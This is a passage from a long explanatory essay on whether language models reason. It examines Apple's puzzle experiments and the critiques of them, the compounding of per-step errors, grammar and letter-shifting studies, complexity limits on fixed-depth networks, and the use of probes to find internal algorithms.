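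Their data also show that the models usually made an illegal move early on, around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten. If a model had stopped only because it was reluctant to continue, the moves it did list would be correct. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models tend to skip the detailed working and go straight to the final list, which could easily lead to early mistakes.

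The stronger reply is that models also failed on puzzles with short solutions. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong at about the fourth. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour takes 24 moves, and performance also collapsed on it. Goedecke later added a note to his post calling the failures on other puzzles the best counter-argument he had received.

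Goedecke also wasn't surprised that supplying the Hanoi algorithm made no difference, since the models already knew it. To answer this objection, Shojaee and colleagues added a similar test on Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. But the method they supplied was backtracking, which means trying each possible move and undoing those that lead to dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so only the Hanoi test cleanly measures how well models carry out prescribed steps. Whether carrying out a known procedure counts as reasoning is a separate question.

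### Impossible crossings and long easy ones

The serious mistake in the first version was in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, and scored them zero for not solving these. Lawsen pointed out that these puzzles have no solution.

The revised version stops at five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues call this a refinement because larger puzzles need a four-person boat and test planning less well. They say their main finding still stands because most of the models already failed with three pairs. That failure did occur in the models they tested, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boat puzzles, which are solvable with at most three pairs. It also solved puzzles with four-person boats and as many as 100 pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a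 three-person boat.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because that puzzle is much easier than the five-pair one, even though it takes more moves. With a boat for four, two whole pairs can cross together, and one pair can row back to pick up the next. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the safety rule never matters, and 100 pairs get across in 197 trips. With five pairs and a boat for three, pairs have to split up, and very few sequences of moves work.

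Lawsen argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a simple rule gives every move. The player moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on every even-numbered turn makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Adding disks makes the solution longer but doesn't change the rule.

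Lawsen noticed that Apple's prompt for Blocks World asked for the minimum sequence of moves. No known method finds the shortest solution quickly in every large case. The checking program accepted any valid solution, so a model that followed the prompt would have worked on a harder problem than it needed to solve. The prompt in the revised version asks only for "the sequence of moves", but Shojaee and colleagues don't mention this change in their answers to critics.

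Apple's researchers accept that move counts aren't comparable between puzzles, and say they use them mainly to follow a model's behaviour within each puzzle. They suggest that models did worse on River Crossing because large versions of it are rare on the web. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check the training data. The explanation also weakens the case for using puzzles to avoid the effects of training data, which was one of Apple's reasons for choosing them.

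### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before, and can't correct a mistake. The probability of a perfect run of $L$ moves is then $p^L$. Over the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle, a model that is right 99.9% of the time has a chance of

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 0.00003, or one in 29,000. The table gives the chance of a perfect run for several sizes:

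| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

A score of zero with ten disks therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the procedure. It might have the procedure but make one error in every hundred moves. Goedecke makes a similar point about people, many of whom can reason but could not write out a thousand correct moves.

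But a small, constant error rate per move doesn't explain Apple's results. If "almost every time" with five disks means 95% of the time, Claude must have gotten about 99.8% of its moves right. At that accuracy it should solve the eight-disk puzzle about two times in three. It almost never did, so its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks. A small error rate doesn't explain the failures on River Crossing either, because a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete an 11-move solution about nine times in ten.

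Shojaee and colleagues report, as another sign of inconsistency, that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but could make more than 100 correct moves with ten. These runs can be compared because the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are exactly the shortest ten-disk solution. But a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would have about a 40% chance of an error in its first 50 moves and a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 without one. Single runs can therefore differ this much by luck, so only a difference in averages would be good evidence of inconsistency.

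A model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so chance also affects its answers. To test whether this caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token. It then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random choice it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. So randomness in picking tokens doesn't explain the failures. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and those errors accumulate too.

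### Why the error rate can rise

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how errors build up when a task requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. The model received the words one at a time and had to keep a running total. For instance, if "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total is 12 after the first word and 7 after the second.

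In the first test, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families had to answer without writing any steps. All but the smallest got the first total right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 words without a mistake. The models' accuracy on individual words also fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues thought the text might have become too long for the models to handle well, or the models might have been copying their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, they replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower at the 100th word than at the first, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the length almost perfectly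 when the earlier answers were correct, but errors in those answers still made them less accurate.

This is good evidence that errors aren't independent, at least for models that answer immediately. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may add more mistakes to a record full of them. The Qwen3 models didn't show the effect in thinking mode, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. It's therefore uncertain whether the effect explains Apple's results, because reasoning models failed there too. But those models wrote their moves in one long answer, whereas Sinha and colleagues tested the effect across separate turns of a conversation.

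Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn and still give the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed only a handful. GPT-5's result is more than twice the length of the ten-disk solution, but adding numbers is easier than keeping track of disks. A model can also add the numbers in groups and then combine the results instead of working in order, a weakness that Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

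They argue that researchers should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. They also show how sensitive the length of a successful run is to accuracy. If errors are independent, the length at which a model has a probability $s$ of making no mistakes is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s = 0.5$, this gives 69 steps for a model that is 99% accurate and 693 for one that is 99.9% accurate. A model needs to get about 99.7% of moves right to solve the eight-disk puzzle half the time, and about 99.93% to solve the ten-disk puzzle as often. A new model might therefore solve puzzles its predecessor failed by making slightly fewer errors, without having learned a new procedure.

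*LEAD* (2026) also attributes failures on long puzzles to errors in carrying out simple steps, and finds that models are unreliable over long sequences unless the task is broken into parts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a combination of methods that completed more than a million steps, roughly the length of the 20-disk solution, without a mistake. Dividing the task can't be enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at eight disks even when it made only a few moves at a time. The million-step result shows that a system built around a language model can reach very low error rates, but it doesn't show that a model writing a single list could.

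### From applying rules to guessing

When a model fails at the Tower of Hanoi, it is hard to tell whether it lost track of the moves or stopped working through the puzzle. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Tal Linzen's group at New York University, uses a task that makes this easier to tell. Models are given a grammar in the prompt and must decide whether a string of symbols belongs to the language it defines. Their answer is just "yes" or "no" rather than a long list.

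A grammar here is a set of rules for replacing symbols. Here is a small one:

$$S \to A\,B \qquad B \to A\,B \qquad A \to x \qquad B \to y$$

Starting from $S$, the rules can produce "x y", "x x y", "x x x y" and so on. The string "x x y" therefore belongs to the language, and "x y x" doesn't. A program generated 200 random grammars, each with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, and strings of up to 50 symbols. A model is extremely unlikely to have seen any of these grammars before.

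Petty and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2025. They weighted the two kinds of string equally, so guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1-mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. GPT-4.1 reached 53.9%, and three small open-weight models scored slightly below 50%. Some models did well on small grammars, but all of them fell to about chance as the number of rules approached 500. Accuracy also dropped quickly as strings got longer, most sharply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

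In their written steps, the models often described a sound method, which is to split the string into parts and check which rules could produce each part. GPT-4.1-mini carried this out correctly for one five-symbol string. On harder problems, models sometimes made a mistake in the steps, but they also switched to arguments unrelated to the rules, such as judging a string by its length. One model was right to reject a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a certain symbol, which the grammar didn't contain either.

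To measure this shift, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the chains of thought of the three GPT-4.1 models into those that applied the rules and those that guessed, and they checked the sorting by hand. The share of answers based on rules peaked at short strings and then fell quickly. The chains of thought also peaked in length, at about 10% of the token limit, and then got shorter, even though the work needed by a standard method for this task grows with the cube of the string's length.

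These models increasingly stopped applying the rules, whereas a model making small, independent errors would keep applying them and sometimes get them wrong. The GPT-4.1 models could describe and use the procedure on small instances, so they did have it in some sense. They still fail the criterion of success on larger instances, which shows that this criterion tests whether a model keeps using a procedure as well as whether it has one.

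The evidence is weaker for o3 and o4-mini, because OpenAI hides their full chains of thought. Petty and colleagues infer from the falling token counts that these models must have switched to guessing too. Shorter chains suggest that the models weren't carrying out the full method on long strings, but don't show what they did instead.

Guessing may also be the only practical option on the largest problems. With 500 rules and 50 symbols, the standard method could take on the order of $500 \times 50^3$, or 62.5 million, elementary steps. No model could write all of these out, and Petty and colleagues expected accuracy to fall to chance at some size. But the models stopped early with about 90% of their allowance unused, which is harder to justify.

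### Whether reasoning should fail gradually

Some researchers draw conclusions from how accuracy declines as problems get harder, as well as from the failures themselves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine families of puzzles. These included the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. A program accepted only fully valid solutions.

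They define reasoning as producing a sequence of steps from the starting position to the goal, where each step obeys the rules and fits the current position. They hypothesize that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually as problems become more complex, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. They report that performance fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that differed between tasks. They also found that longer chains of thought didn't reliably help, and that doing better on one family of puzzles didn't carry over to others. They conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics.

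The hypothesis conflicts with a formula in their own paper. They too put the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi at roughly $p^L$, and they write that this leads to a sharp collapse. A program that always applies the right procedure but makes a random slip once in a thousand moves would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles and only 13% of eleven-disk puzzles. The collapse looks sudden mainly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

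They define the threshold for collapse as the level of complexity at which accuracy falls most steeply. Any declining curve has a steepest part, so finding one doesn't show that the model changed from one way of working to another.

In some tasks, the difficulty itself jumps. One of Utsho and colleagues' nine task families is Boolean satisfiability, where the solver must make a list of conditions true by setting each variable to "true" or "false". They point out that random problems of a standard type are hardest at about 4.26 conditions per variable. A conventional search program with a time limit could also start failing suddenly near that point. But a model that relies on familiar examples could get worse gradually if longer examples became steadily rarer in its training data.

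A model that applies a procedure could therefore show a sudden drop, and one that matches patterns could show a gradual drop. The other part of their hypothesis, that a reasoning system should keep its steps consistent as problems grow, is more useful because it concerns the kind of mistake a model makes. But one misplaced disk can make all the later moves illegal, so a single slip can look like a complete loss of the procedure. An experimenter could tell the two apart by correcting the first wrong move and letting the model continue. A model that can still apply the procedure should then make correct moves until its next slip.

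### Retesting newer models

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck claimed in July 2026 that models from GPT-5.5 onwards are free of the training quirk he blames for Apple's results. The experiments above all used earlier models, so they cannot test this claim. The newest OpenAI model they included was GPT-5 Pro, which Utsho and colleagues tested in a study that still reported collapses.

The closest evidence from a later model is GPT-5.4's near-perfect score on Jiang and Zhai's lines of up to 1,024 people. This suggests that newer models can handle much larger instances than the models Apple tested could, but that task has a shortcut, so the result can't replace a rerun of Apple's puzzles.

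Bubeck attributes the failures to a quirk of training, but Subbarao Kambhampati has a different explanation. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple had found the limit of the models' training and ability to follow steps, which he calls the "inference horizon". He said newer models appear to have pushed it further, though unevenly. On his account, a newer model might solve the eight-disk puzzle easily and still collapse at a larger size. Bubeck's claim is also compatible with some failures on very long lists, since even a tiny error rate adds up.

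Apple's revised paper includes the prompts and describes the checking programs, so other researchers could rerun the tests on larger puzzles. They would also need puzzles with unfamiliar rules, because Apple's have been famous since June 2025 and a developer could have trained a newer model specifically on them.

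## Whether simple tasks require reasoning at all

Some critics think that puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi are unsuitable tests of reasoning because a model can pass them without reasoning. Many synthetic tasks have a fixed procedure that always gives the right answer, and they hold that following such a procedure takes care but no reasoning. On this view, passing doesn't show that a model reasons, and failing shows only that it is bad at following procedures.

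Even when a model uses exactly the method the designer intended, the critics deny that this method is reasoning. Their complaint differs from the one about shortcuts, where a model passes by using statistical cues. The critics object, for example, to an experiment in which networks learned to scramble short strings of letters.

### Two operations on a string of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on only generated letter problems, to control everything the models had seen. Each problem consists of a string of letters and a list of operations. The operation F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end.

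Take the string APPL with the operations F1 and F2. A is the 1st letter, so it becomes the 14th, N. P is the 16th, and 16 + 13 = 29 is three places past Z, so it becomes C. L is the 12th and becomes the 25th, Y. F1 therefore turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 moves the N to the end:

$$\text{APPL} \xrightarrow{\ F1\ } \text{NCCY} \xrightarrow{\ F2\ } \text{CCYN}$$

The training text includes the intermediate string, so the models learn to write NCCY before CCYN, and a program can check both. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on problems that differed from the training data in their operations, length or format. The table gives the results for changes of operation and string length:

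| Test problems | Steps and answer both correct |
|---|---|
| The same pairs of operations as in training | 100% |
| A new pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A pair with one unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| A pair of unfamiliar operations | 0% |
| Strings of two, three, five or six letters, after training on four | 0% |

Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations also failed when that number changed. One model, trained only on applying F1 twice, was asked to apply it once to AABD. It wrote some extra letters and ended with AABD, the result of applying F1 twice. Accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers changed the format of the problems by inserting, deleting or replacing more symbols.

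Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage", a form of pattern matching that works only close to the training distribution. They support this with a theorem. If no error can cost more than $B$, the expected error on the test problems is at most

$$\text{training error} + 2B\,\Delta + \text{a term for the limited sample}$$

where $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test problems, the measure that Højer uses for stability. But when the test problems never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1. The theorem then limits the error to $2B$ or more, although no error can exceed $B$ anyway. It is compatible with a perfect score on new problems, so the conclusion depends entirely on the experiments.

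### What the models did wrong

The tests with unfamiliar operations are weak evidence, because neither a model nor a person could interpret the label F2 without having seen it before.

A new pair of familiar operations makes a fairer test. In one version, the models trained on F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2, and then had to apply F1 twice. They got the intermediate string right every time but the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a similar failure by a model trained only on F1 F2. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC. Its only mistake was to write F2 instead of F1 as the next instruction, which it then carried out correctly by moving the U to the end.

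The few right answers fit this explanation. For a string like ANAN, F1 and F2 both give NANA, so a model that confuses them still answers correctly. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 are of this kind, so a model that always applied F2 after F1 would score 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

The models also had no evidence against a narrower rule. In the three training pairs, F2 always followed an initial F1, so "after F1, do F2" fitted them as well as "do what the second label says", much as "keep the blue shape" fitted the coloured grids. The experiment shows that the models learned the narrower rule, but they had only three pairs to learn from.

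The models quickly learned to handle the new operations after Zhao and colleagues added new examples amounting to only about 0.015% of the data. The researchers call this kind of fine-tuning a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar problems, but the quick learning could also mean that the models already had nearly everything they needed. An experiment with more operations could help decide between these explanations by fine-tuning a model to repeat one operation and testing whether it then repeats the others.

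In another test, models trained to apply F1 and then F2 had to apply F2 first. Their intermediate strings were all wrong because they kept to the order they had learned. Their final answers were still all correct, since F1 changes the letters and F2 only moves them, so the order doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues call such steps unfaithful, but the models may have done exactly what they wrote, in which case the steps were faithful and only broke the instructions. When the researchers added an operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter, models trained to combine it with F2 in one order scored zero on the other.

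### Goedecke's objections

Goedecke argues in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that this experiment can't support broad conclusions about reasoning models. His main objection is that applying a letter operation "isn't reasoning, it's computation". In his view, reasoning requires choosing between approaches, with the option of giving one up and trying another. Reasoning models do this constantly, often after writing "wait", but the letter task doesn't require it.

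A defender of the experiment can reply that its main finding is negative. A model that can apply F1 once but not twice fails even when it doesn't have to choose an approach. This reply supports using an easy task to find a weakness, but it gives less support to Zhao and colleagues' claim about chains of thought in general, because a weakness on a task without choices doesn't show how a model behaves when it has choices to make.

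Goedecke also argues that reasoning probably needs human language, because a sophisticated activity needs a sophisticated tool. This seems too strong as a claim about reasoning in general, since people also reason with algebraic notation and diagrams, and Nwadike and colleagues accept programs and visual sketches as written reasoning. But Goedecke later explained that he meant language models, and every successful reasoning model so far reasons in natural language. That is a good reason to doubt that models trained only on letters can stand in for these models.

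His third objection is about size. He describes a model of about 600,000 parameters, and he doubts that anyone could have built a reasoning model even on GPT-3.5, which was much larger. The study's current version partly addresses this by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, which failed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on two-operation problems. On new pairs of operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. On problems with one or three operations, neither scored above 0.26%.

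However, these larger models were fine-tuned on about three million examples of one narrow kind of problem (24,000 steps with 128 examples each). The result shows that such fine-tuning can make a large model as rigid as a small one, but the same model might have succeeded before fine-tuning if the prompt had explained what F1 and F2 do. Trying that would be a more direct test.

Goedecke's last objection is that the study never compares the models with people. People also rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and reason badly outside their own field, so he thinks the "principled reasoner" that the models fall short of is an ideal that doesn't exist. The study's defenders could reply that whether a model has learned a rule doesn't depend on how well people do. They could add that an adult who had learned F1 and F2 would presumably have no trouble applying F1 twice, though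 nobody has run this test. A fair comparison would be difficult because an adult already knows how to follow a list of instructions, whereas the networks had to learn what one is from the same few examples.

That difference results from the study's main strength. Training a model from scratch is the only way to know exactly what is new to it. F1 is ROT-13, a well-known cipher that appears all over the web, so an ordinary language model was almost certainly trained on examples of it. The drawback of training from scratch is that the model has no other training to draw on.

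### Different training, different results

Later experiments suggest that the failure depends on how a model is trained. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) studied models that learn individual steps and then have to combine them. They prove that the error on a whole chain is at most the sum of the errors on its steps times a constant that doesn't grow with the number of steps. Roughly, a model that gets each step wrong once in a thousand cases should get a nine-step chain wrong at most about nine times in a thousand. The proof assumes that the model has practised each kind of step.

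Their experiments, like Zhao and colleagues', used operations on strings of symbols, but had the opposite result. Models trained on shorter or restricted chains solved longer, unfamiliar ones if they had learned to write out their steps, and failed if they hadn't. Keeping an explicit record of the current state was crucial, which may explain the difference. In the HUSP example, the model made its mistake in the record itself, where it wrote F2 as the operation still to do.

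Reinforcement learning can also help. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on problems needing at most four steps generalised to problems needing up to 11.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 8 from 12, 4 and 5, the player might start with 12 − 4 = 8, find that the 5 is left over, and try 12 / 4 + 5 instead. After reinforcement learning, models that had mastered puzzles with three and four numbers could also solve some with five and six. They solved about 40% of the six-number puzzles, by the lenient standard of getting at least one of 32 attempts right. The researchers also removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, and the model still learned to use it. Programs can generate Countdown puzzles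 and check the answers, but solving them involves the false starts that Goedecke asks for, so his objection to the letter task doesn't apply to synthetic tasks in general.

The evidence from large commercial models is less favourable. *COGITAO* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on sequences of operations on coloured grids, such as moving a shape up and then rotating it. Both did reasonably well on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. They did better when the prompt named the operations than when it used codes like "t1", whose meaning they had to infer from examples. So some of the difficulty was in working out what the operations were, and the rest may have been in combining them.

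These results are evidence against generalizing the letter study's findings to all chains of thought. Whether a model learns to recombine familiar steps depends on the variety of its training problems, the form of its written steps and the training method.

### The limit on fixed-depth networks

Goedecke informally requires that a task involve several possible approaches. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more exactly, as search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the intermediate states. Their example of something that doesn't qualify is a fixed list of operations, such as applying $f_2$, then $f_1$, then $f_3$ to an input, which is almost exactly the letter task.

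They chose this boundary because of a result in complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a computation needs. The result concerns threshold circuits, which consist of simple gates that each switch on when enough of their inputs are on. These circuits can get wider as the input gets longer, but their number of layers stays the same. They can compute anything that a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute in one forward pass. The same is true of Mamba and similar state-space models, even though they appear to carry a running state from one token to the next.

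Complexity theorists expect, but haven't proved, that fixed-depth threshold circuits can't do certain computations in which the number of dependent steps grows with the input. This is why Merrill and Sabharwal's idealised transformer needed written steps to follow a route through one-way links. With $t$ intermediate tokens, such a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

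A problem stated as a long list of steps can sometimes be solved without carrying them out one by one. Suppose a problem applies a hundred operations to a four-letter string, each either F1 or F2. Applying F1 twice restores the string, as does applying F2 four times, and the order of the operations doesn't matter. A solver therefore only needs to find whether the number of F1s is odd and the remainder when the number of F2s is divided by four. There are eight possible results, and a fixed-depth threshold circuit can do this kind of counting, so the letter task would not run into the limit even with very long lists of operations.

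### Letters, wumpuses and disks

Letter shifting is not reasoning by Nwadike and colleagues' criterion, because the problem lists the operations in advance, the intermediate strings don't affect which operation comes next, and the solver stops at the end of the list.

The wumpus problem meets both conditions if the chains vary in length, because each rule depends on the last conclusion and the solver stops on reaching a colour. But the solver doesn't have to choose between approaches. Even the five-step version, where the path branches at the tumpus, has no branches for a solver who works backwards, because only jompuses are bright, only yumpuses are jompuses, and so on back to the wumpus. A solver can also apply every rule that fits, add the results to the known facts and repeat until nothing new appears. By Goedecke's standard this is computation, but by Nwadike and colleagues' standard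 it can be reasoning.

The Tower of Hanoi is harder to classify because the way to solve it depends on what the solver knows. Someone who has never seen the puzzle must try moves, run into dead ends and look for a pattern, which is clearly a search. A solver who knows the solution can work out each move from the turn number without looking at the disks. On turn 12, for example, the third-smallest disk moves because 12 can be halved twice, to 6 and then 3, before reaching an odd number. The number of disks also fixes the length of the solution in advance.

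Discovering the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi therefore meets the criterion, but executing it doesn't. Apple's puzzle experiments mostly measured execution, since the models had already learned the method. River Crossing with few pairs, by contrast, has no such simple rule, so the solver has to search for a safe sequence of trips.

### Long addition and silent reasoning

This criterion has the odd consequence that a person who adds 478 and 256 on paper isn't reasoning. The person adds 8 and 6, writes 4, carries 1, and continues one column at a time to the left until the answer is 734. The order of the columns is fixed, and the length of the numbers determines how many there are. Goedecke would probably accept this consequence and call the addition computation. But Mondorf and Plank define reasoning as drawing conclusions from available information, and they would have trouble excluding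 the addition, because each carry follows from the digits before it.

The answer also depends on how one describes the procedure. "Add the digits and any carry" is a single step that a person repeats in every column. "If there is a carry, add the digits and one, and otherwise just add the digits" is a choice that depends on the intermediate state. Both describe the same addition. In general, if $c(s)$ is the step that a system chooses in state $s$, one can define a single step

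$$F(s) = f_{c(s)}(s)$$

that includes the choice. A procedure that seems to choose its steps can always be rewritten as the repetition of one step. Even letter shifting can pass as a choice if the state includes the list of operations still to do, as it does in Zhao and colleagues' chains of thought. The requirement that the next step depend on the state therefore excludes very little unless one also says what may count as a state.

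The stopping condition rules out more, but it still lets in procedures that are not searches. One such procedure starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops at 1. Starting from 6, it takes eight steps (3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1), and starting from 8, it takes three. Both the next operation and the stopping point depend on the current number, but the solver never has to look for anything. The criterion picks out computations of variable length, and searches are only one kind.

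Nwadike and colleagues don't deny that a model can reason silently. They compare a model that writes nothing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose inability to speak did not impair his reasoning, although other people needed his speech device to follow it. But if reasoning requires a number of steps with no fixed limit, a single forward pass can never qualify. A network that silently worked out that Max is a tumpus, then a rompus, then bright would fail this criterion even though it went through the same steps as a model that writes them down, because it would run out of layers on a long enough chain.

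The complexity result doesn't rule out models solving short instances silently. It shows only that silent reasoning has a much lower limit than written reasoning, which is a poor reason to say that models aren't reasoning when they solve problems within that limit. People have limits too, since few could follow a hundred rules about invented creatures in their heads. Written chains of thought are also limited, because a model can only handle so much text at once.

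The ceiling also depends on the model's design. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one that runs the same layers repeatedly before it answers, on the task of telling whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The ordinary transformer could follow one more link than in training before its accuracy fell to chance, even with several times as many parameters. The looped one stayed perfect up to 1.6 times the training length without writing any steps, but then its accuracy collapsed too. Nwadike and colleagues doubt that such designs will replace written steps, because repeated passes are hard to run in parallel and developers usually have to fix their number in advance. These practical objections don't affect whether a looped model reasons.

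Their criterion is most useful as advice on designing tests. As a definition of reasoning, it would strike many people as too narrow in some cases and too broad in others.

### Passing and failing an easy task

If the critics are right that letter shifting requires no reasoning, passing the test doesn't show reasoning. Failing it could still be informative, because carrying out simple steps reliably may be one part of reasoning. A system that can't do this will reach wrong conclusions however well it chooses its steps. Weston and colleagues called their bAbI stories prerequisites in the same sense.

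Failing an easy test can be much stronger evidence about whether a system reasons than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of systems that reason would pass, and so would 80% of systems that don't. A system that reasons is then only slightly more likely to pass, but a system that doesn't is 20 times as likely to fail (20% versus 1%). If 15% of each group also fail for an unrelated reason, such as an unfamiliar format, the failure rates become about 32% and 16%, and a system that doesn't reason is only twice as likely to fail. Failure is therefore strong evidence only if the experimenter can rule out other causes.

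*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a model that may have solved a puzzle without reasoning. Bhatia trained a small GPT from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. The model then solved 99.9% of random boards. On 2,996 of the 3,000 test boards, its moves exactly matched those of the program that had produced the training solutions. But on a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then attempted an illegal one. It did the same on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop.

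The format was the same as in training, and the task required no long run of correct moves, so neither format nor solution length explains the failure. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no starting position that close. The network had seen nearly solved boards, but only at the end of long solutions. Its success on random boards suggested that it stopped when the tiles were in order, but its behavior on the solved board showed that it had learned some other rule. The 15 puzzle also appears to meet Nwadike and colleagues' criterion, since the right move and the stopping point depend on the board. A high score on such a task evidently doesn't show that the model's own stopping point depends on the input in the right way.

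Failures on long instances are harder to interpret. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave commercial models an even simpler task than Zhao and colleagues did. The models had to replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. In a four-letter alphabet, ADBAA becomes BACBB. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet worked without outside tools such as calculators and answered ten problems in each reply. The researchers also tested most of these models on long addition, and two Gemini models on a multiplication task from quantum physics.

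Accuracy was nearly perfect on short strings and then collapsed. The length at which this happened ranged from 7 to 344 across the 19 combinations of model and task. If errors were independent, accuracy would decline exponentially with length, and Hou and colleagues could reject this for all 19. One formula that fits the data is

$$\text{accuracy} = \exp\!\left(-\beta_0\, N\, \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

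where $N$ is the length, $\beta_0$ is the basic error rate and $\alpha$ measures how quickly errors become more common. With $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1$, which means independent errors, accuracy would be 95% at 50 letters and 90% at 100. If $\alpha$ is 1.03 instead, it would be 81% at 50 letters and 15% at 100. Other formulas fit about as well, and Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

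These models clearly know which letter comes next in the alphabet, but their failures show that they would be unreliable on an argument with hundreds of steps if they had to write it out in one go and couldn't check it. Whether that makes them worse at reasoning depends on whether a reasoner has to carry out every step reliably without help. A mathematician who often makes mistakes in long sums can still be excellent, partly because she can check her work or use a calculator. A model that can write and run a program has a similar remedy, although it must notice that it needs one.

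A failure is therefore better evidence of a missing ability when the problem is short and the model has shown that it understands the instructions. The letter models' failure to apply F1 twice is good evidence because they had just applied it correctly once, though only about those models and their narrow training. Among Apple's results, Claude's failure on the 11-move River Crossing puzzle is stronger evidence than its failure to list the 255 moves for the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, because the first task was short and the model had to find the solution as well as write it down.

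## Finding the steps of an algorithm inside the model

Under the definition of reasoning as an internal algorithm, a model has to compute the intermediate results that a solution needs, and its answer has to depend on them. A lookup table can contain the right answer to every wumpus problem, but it doesn't meet this definition because it never computes intermediate results, such as that Max is a rompus. Lin and colleagues' arithmetic network apparently didn't meet it either on the problems it solved by just adding up signed numbers.

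To apply the definition, researchers need a hypothesis about which algorithm the model uses. A solver could also work backwards from the question: rompuses are bright, tumpuses are rompuses, wumpuses are tumpuses, and Max is a wumpus. This solver never derives "Max is a rompus", so an experimenter who looked only for that result would wrongly conclude that the solver doesn't reason.

### Why a probe is not enough

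Researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from the model's activations. To look for "Max is a rompus", they could run the model on thousands of wumpus problems, record the activations at the last word from a middle layer, and train the probe to name the kind of creature Max is shown to be after two steps. If the probe does well on new problems, those activations contain the information.

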